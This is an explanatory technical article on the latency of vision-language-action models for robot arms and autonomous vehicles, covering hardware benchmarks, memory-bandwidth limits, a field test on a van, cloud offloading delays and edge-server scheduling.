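Many newer systems use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single large network that takes camera images and text and produces a robot's movements or a car's path. These models need far more computation than the networks of 2018. Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) estimate in *Can the Cloud Drive?* that one inference takes 1.7 trillion operations for a compact end-to-end driving network and 60 trillion for a VLA model, about 35 times as many.

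In October 2026, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, published timings of 18 open VLA models on a Jetson AGX Thor. The models control robot arms, not cars, and each ran alone on the board. Median inference time ranged from 77 ms to 6.3 s. The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation, measured on a logarithmic scale. The way a model generates its actions mattered much more:

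- Flow matching starts from random numbers and refines a whole sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, each of which took 4 to 107 ms.
- Parallel decoding produces the whole sequence in one pass.
- Token-by-token decoding writes the actions out like text, at 20 to 52 ms per token. Some models also write out their reasoning before they act.

The table shows six of the models. The third column covers repeated runs on the same input, and the last column shows how much the median time varied across 24 different images from one task.

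| Model and method | Median time | 5th to 95th percentile | Spread across images |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, flow matching | 77 ms | 76–79 ms | 3% |
| GR00T N1.7, flow matching | 119 ms | 111–126 ms | 15% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, parallel decoding | 250 ms | 243–360 ms | 10% |
| MolmoAct2, token by token | 1,275 ms | 1,271–1,281 ms | 122% |
| DeepThinkVLA, reasoning first | 2,396 ms | 2,384–2,411 ms | 20% |
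| VLA-0, token by token | 6,293 ms | 6,244–6,310 ms | 12% |

Most models took nearly the same time on every run when they ran alone on the same input, which is encouraging for setting a time limit. MolmoAct2's time varied by less than 1% on a single image, but that understates its variation, because the model generates a different number of tokens for different images.

### Why memory bandwidth sets the limit

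A kernel takes roughly as long as the slower of its computation and its memory traffic, and in many VLA models the memory traffic is slower. Each refinement step processes only a few tokens but must read all the weights in the part of the network that generates actions. In the fastest version of π0.5, a widely used robot model, one step reads 322 megabytes of weights. This would take 1.18 ms at the board's peak bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second, while the arithmetic would take about 0.02 ms. The measured time was 1.92 ms. Doubling the GPU's computing speed would therefore hardly shorten this step, though doubling its memory bandwidth could.

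Parsa and colleagues make the same calculation for Alpamayo, a driving model with about ten billion parameters. It writes 16 reasoning tokens, reading 15.6 gigabytes of weights for each. It then produces a path in 17 steps, reading 22.9 gigabytes in each. The total is about 639 gigabytes per decision. A B300, NVIDIA's server GPU of 2025, sustains about 5,600 gigabytes per second, so the reading alone takes 114 ms. The Jetson Thor would need at least 2.3 s.

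Memory bandwidth doesn't limit every stage. Xu and colleagues found that the time to read a long prompt and process images depended more on how well the software used the GPU than on memory bandwidth. With better software and weights stored in fewer bits, the time for π0.5 fell from 318 to 44 ms and the time for GR00T N1.7 fell from 119 to 46 ms. The software that gave the largest gains existed for only those two of the 18 models. It also did not speed up the CPU's preparation of the images, so that step's share of the total time in GR00T N1.7 grew from 12% to 39%. About a third of the preparation time was spent waking CPU threads that had gone idle while the GPU worked.

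Faster software can also change what a model does. When Xu and colleagues compiled π0.5 twice with the same settings, the two versions could give opposite commands to the robot's gripper for the same image. Engineers who install a faster version therefore have to retest its behaviour as well as its timing.

### What FlashDrive gains on a workstation and on a car-sized board

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, cut the latency of Alpamayo 1.5 from 717 to 151 ms on a workstation GPU. They shortened each of its four stages in a different way:

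| Stage | Before | After | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing the images | 87 ms | 12 ms | process only the newest of four successive frames |
| Reading images and text into the language model | 165 ms | 47 ms | reuse stored results from the previous run |
| Writing the reasoning | 272 ms | 45 ms | let a small model draft several tokens at once |
| Producing the path | 193 ms | 47 ms | skip four of eight refinement steps |

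The best of six predicted paths was on average 0.84 m from the path the car took, up from 0.77 m before the changes. In 100 simulated drives, collisions fell from 19% to 15% and wrong-lane driving rose from 45% to 51%. With so few drives, both differences could be due to chance.

On the Jetson Thor, which is closer to what a car would carry, the same changes cut the time from 3.8 s to 0.94 s. A car at 15 m/s covers 14 m in 0.94 s. Li and colleagues add that real driving usually needs several candidate paths. With six paths, the Thor took 1.5 s.

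The drafting step may also make the timing less regular. The large model checks the small model's draft and keeps an average of 5.6 tokens per round, so a typical 16-token explanation takes about three rounds. The draft would probably be wrong more often in an unusual scene. If the large model kept only one token per round, it would need 16 rounds, so drafting improves the worst case much less than the average.

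### A van with a 1.2-second deadline

In November 2026, *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* reported tests of six such models on a full-size electric van that carried a workstation GPU. A separate controller followed each plan until the next one arrived. The researchers measured the time from the camera reading to the finished plan while the van was parked, and a model passed if 95% of its plans met a 1.2 s deadline. They then used five of the models to drive the van at up to 4 m/s along a 143 m route that included a right turn, with a safety driver ready to take over.

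| Model | Inference, median | Camera to plan, median | Camera to plan, p95 | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 0.05 s | 0.72 s | 0.77 s | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | 0.11 s | 0.82 s | 0.88 s | 5 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 0.56 s | 0.88 s | 1.01 s | 4 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.74 s | 1.15 s | 1.204 s | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVA | 1.03 s | 1.52 s | 1.58 s | 0 of 5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.62 s | 1.97 s | 2.10 s | not driven |

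Five of the six models met the deadline on inference time, but only three met it on the total time from camera image to plan. The two that met it only on inference time, ReCogDrive and DriveVA, had the highest scores on a standard driving benchmark. A developer who chose by benchmark score and inference time would have picked a model that never finished the route.

A faster chip would do little to reduce the delay of LTF, a small network without a language model. Inference takes 0.05 s of its 0.72 s delay, so a GPU ten times as fast would cut the delay by about 6%. On the road, most of the delay came from the cameras. About 0.63 s passed between the exposure of the oldest of LTF's three images and the arrival of the last one, from a side camera.

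DriveVA's delay grew further after each plan was finished. The software sampled a frame every 0.5 s and started each run only on a frame sampled after the previous run had ended, so plans came 1.5 s apart. Each plan was about 1.5 s old when it arrived and stayed in use for another 1.5 s, so its average age while in use should be about 2.25 s. The measured median was 2.26 s.

Other programs on the van slowed the models even though the GPU was powerful. ReCogDrive took 0.63 s when nothing else was running and 1.33 s with the van's standard programs, while WAM-Flow went from 0.90 to 2.66 s. Three display tools and camera image compression were using most of the computer's processor time. Closing the display tools cut the times to 0.74 s for ReCogDrive and 1.21 s for WAM-Flow. Even with nothing else running, three of five models were at least 15% slower than on a laboratory computer with the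 same type of GPU.

The trips don't prove that lateness caused the failures. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 ms, too little to explain five failed trips. When the researchers delayed each plan by an extra second, so that the plans in use were 2.3 s old, LTF steered jerkily but completed all three trips. With two extra seconds, it left its lane on both trips. In an earlier slow test, DriveVA's safety driver took over seven times. A rater who didn't know which controller was running blamed one takeover on an outdated command, four on bad plans and two on outside causes.

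The deadline was therefore generous for that route and speed, as the researchers acknowledge. At 4 m/s the van moves 4.8 m in 1.2 s, but a car at 15 m/s moves 18 m in the same time. In a simulator, they enforced a 500 ms deadline and repeated the previous command whenever a plan was late. SimLingo, a driving model that takes about 600 ms to produce a plan, collided on 80–90% of routes.

### Sending the work to a server

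The main argument for remote computing is cost. A private car is parked about 95% of the time, so its expensive onboard computer is mostly idle, while a shared server can work for whichever cars are on the road. Parsa and colleagues estimate that onboard hardware for a VLA model would cost up to $8,500 per car per year. In July 2026 they published a calculation, using New York City as an example, of whether servers could do the work instead. It relies on technical specifications and assumed values, and the complete system was not measured on the road.

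A car can send its raw sensor data, at about 100 megabits per second. It can also process the images partly and send the resulting features at 25 megabits per second, or do most of the perception itself and send 3. The calculation splits the delay for each decision into nine parts. These are the values when the car sends features:

| Part of the delay | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Camera and lidar readings | 5 ms |
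| Encoding on board | 5–8 ms |
| Waiting for a share of the radio link | near 0 to more than 50 ms |
| Sending over the air | 0.1–4 ms |
| From the antenna to the server | 0.5–10 ms |
| Queue for a GPU | near 0 to 5 ms |
| Inference | 1 ms (compact), 58 ms (vision-language), 145 ms (VLA) |
| Return over the air | 1–2 ms |
| Safety checks and command to the car | 3 ms |

Other users affect the radio wait most. Cars that share an antenna's cell divide its capacity, and the average wait is

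wait = (D/C) × u / (1 − u)

D is the amount of data in one upload, C is the capacity of the cell, and u is the share of that capacity in use. The assumed capacity with 5G-Advanced, the current upgrade of 5G, is about 700 megabits per second. Each car sends 2.5 megabits ten times a second, so the cell can support at most 28 cars, or 27 with interference between their signals. The table leaves out interference and uses the paper's formula for rare long waits, which gives an upper limit.

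| Cars sharing the cell | Average wait | Limit that 1 upload in 100,000 may exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 ms | 61 ms |
| 20 | 9 ms | 155 ms |
| 26 | 46 ms | 704 ms |

With 20 cars, the rare long wait alone exceeds the 100 ms budget, even though the average wait looks harmless. Parsa and colleagues expect an average of ten cars per cell if a tenth of New York's vehicles drive themselves, and a busy junction would have more.

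The queue at the server behaves similarly. If requests arrive at random and one GPU needs 10 ms for each, the average wait is 5 ms when the GPU is busy half the time and 45 ms when it is busy 90% of the time. Parsa and colleagues keep the queue short by adding GPUs, typically 15–25% more than the average load requires. Isolation on board also requires spare hardware, but many cars share the spare GPUs at the server.

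One study tested two response-time limits. A server that steers the car directly must answer within 100 ms. A server that only refines a longer-term plan may take 300 ms, if an onboard system can react within 100 ms without it. Of 1,296 combinations of network, model, upload type, number of self-driving cars and hours of use, 487 met the 100 ms limit with 2026 GPUs and 903 met the 300 ms limit.

No vision-language-action (VLA) combination met the 100 ms budget in 2026, because the fixed delays alone exceed it. In the calculation, these delays fall below 100 ms in 2027. With ten cars per cell, a VLA model would meet the budget from about 2028 on a 6G network, but not on 5G-Advanced at any point in the study period. These results depend on the software, since storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 would roughly halve the 114 ms spent reading memory.

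The assumptions about the car are optimistic. The calculation allows 5 ms for sensing, but on the test van the last camera image arrived 0.63 s after the first exposure, and the camera pipeline on PerceptIn's shuttles took about 80 ms. On either vehicle, most or all of the 100 ms would be gone before an upload began. None of the nine parts covers a lost connection or a switch from one antenna to the next. Even a combination that passes may be late once in 100,000 decisions, which at ten decisions a second is once every 2.8 hours for each car. Late results would also tend to cluster when the cell is crowded.

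### Several networks on one server GPU

A small edge server may have only one GPU for several networks, so every request it accepts delays the others. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeServing*, run one batch of requests at a time, which makes execution times predictable, and let networks stop early when the queues grow. Before each run, the software estimates how long every other request will have waited by the time the run ends. It gives each waiting request a score of

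e^(w/τ − 1)

where w is its waiting time and τ is the deadline, and limits the score so that hopelessly late requests don't dominate. It then serves the network that leaves the smallest total.

The EdgeServing tests ran three image classifiers on a desktop GPU with a 50 ms deadline. At 960 requests a second, 15% of results were late when the server always ran the full networks. With EdgeServing, which can stop a network at an early exit, fewer than 1% were late, but accuracy fell from 77% under light load to 60% under heavy load. On a Jetson Orin Nano with a 100 ms deadline, accuracy fell from about 75% to 20% as the board became saturated. The earliest exits identify only about 7% of images correctly, so their results can be nearly useless even when they arrive on time.

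Adding up the scores can also make a single urgent request miss its deadline. Suppose one request has waited 40 ms and needs 10 ms of GPU time, while three requests for another network have waited 10 ms and need 15 ms as a batch. Serving the urgent request first would meet all four deadlines but leave a total score of 1.65. Serving the batch first leaves a lower total, 1.11, so under this rule the batch goes first and the urgent request is late. This is acceptable for a service where only the average number of violations matters, but not if the urgent request contains an image of a pedestrian.

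Cao and colleagues also assume that requests arrive independently, but cars stuck in the same traffic would probably send their hardest scenes at the same time. Each of the study's tests lasted 20 seconds.

### What has to stay on board

A car that loses its link still has to see obstacles, keep its lane, brake and reach a safe place to stop. At normal road speeds it needs its own detector and planner to do this, because a saved plan would take it too far without new information. Each plan in the test van covers 4 s. If no new plan arrives, the controller holds its last command for another 1.5 s and then stops the van. The van could therefore travel for 5.5 s on old information, which is 22 m at 4 m/s but 82 m at 15 m/s.

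That fallback can be smaller than the model on the server. Parsa and colleagues estimate that a compact driving network needs 85 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and a full VLA model needs 3,000. Preparing features for the server takes another 550 TOPS, so a car that does this and runs the compact network needs about a fifth of the computing power required to run everything on board. AutoMoT, which runs a slow reasoning model beside a fast planner, would suit this division, with the slow model on the server. But the fast network, the feature extraction and the car's other programs would still share one onboard chip, so they could delay each other.

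A drone has to keep even more on board. A control loop that runs 250 times a second leaves 4 ms for each step, and the assumed average 5G delays for sending, routing and returning data add up to 10 ms. With 6G they would add up to about 1.7 ms, but a drone that depended on the link to stay level would fall if the link failed. Flight control, position estimation and obstacle avoidance during landing therefore have to run on the drone. A server could help with mapping or route planning.

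### Whether spare capacity lasts

The peak computing speed of NVIDIA's server GPUs rose 12-fold between the A100 of 2020 and the B300 of 2025, but their memory bandwidth rose only about fourfold. Models that generate long sequences of tokens benefit mainly from higher memory bandwidth. Parsa and colleagues forecast that VLA models will fit the 100 ms budget from 2027, assuming that the models stop growing. If the data a model reads per decision grew by 31% a year and memory bandwidth kept growing at its recent rate, also 31%, the reading time would not fall.

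Designers have so far tended to use the extra speed for more computation. FlashDrive took 0.94 s to produce a single path on the Jetson Thor. Producing six paths instead added more than half a second, which offset part of the time saved by the optimization. On the benchmark used in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, DiffusionDrive, a conventional network, scored 88.1 out of 100 and took 85 ms on the researchers' GPU. DriveVA, the best of the large models, scored 91.2 but took 947 ms, about 11 times as long. The extra time could still be worthwhile, because a large model may avoid crashes in rare situations that barely affect an average score.

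Larger models can still run quickly, however. π0.5 has more than four billion parameters and ran in 44 ms on the Thor after optimization, and parallel decoding avoids most of the repeated reading of weights. A designer who chose such a model, kept it fixed through several generations of chips and avoided adding other programs would have a lasting margin. The margin would need to be a written requirement, such as a maximum share of the GPU, CPU and memory bandwidth under the heaviest load, because each new feature would otherwise seem small enough to fit. Even then, a faster chip can't shorten a camera delay like the van's.
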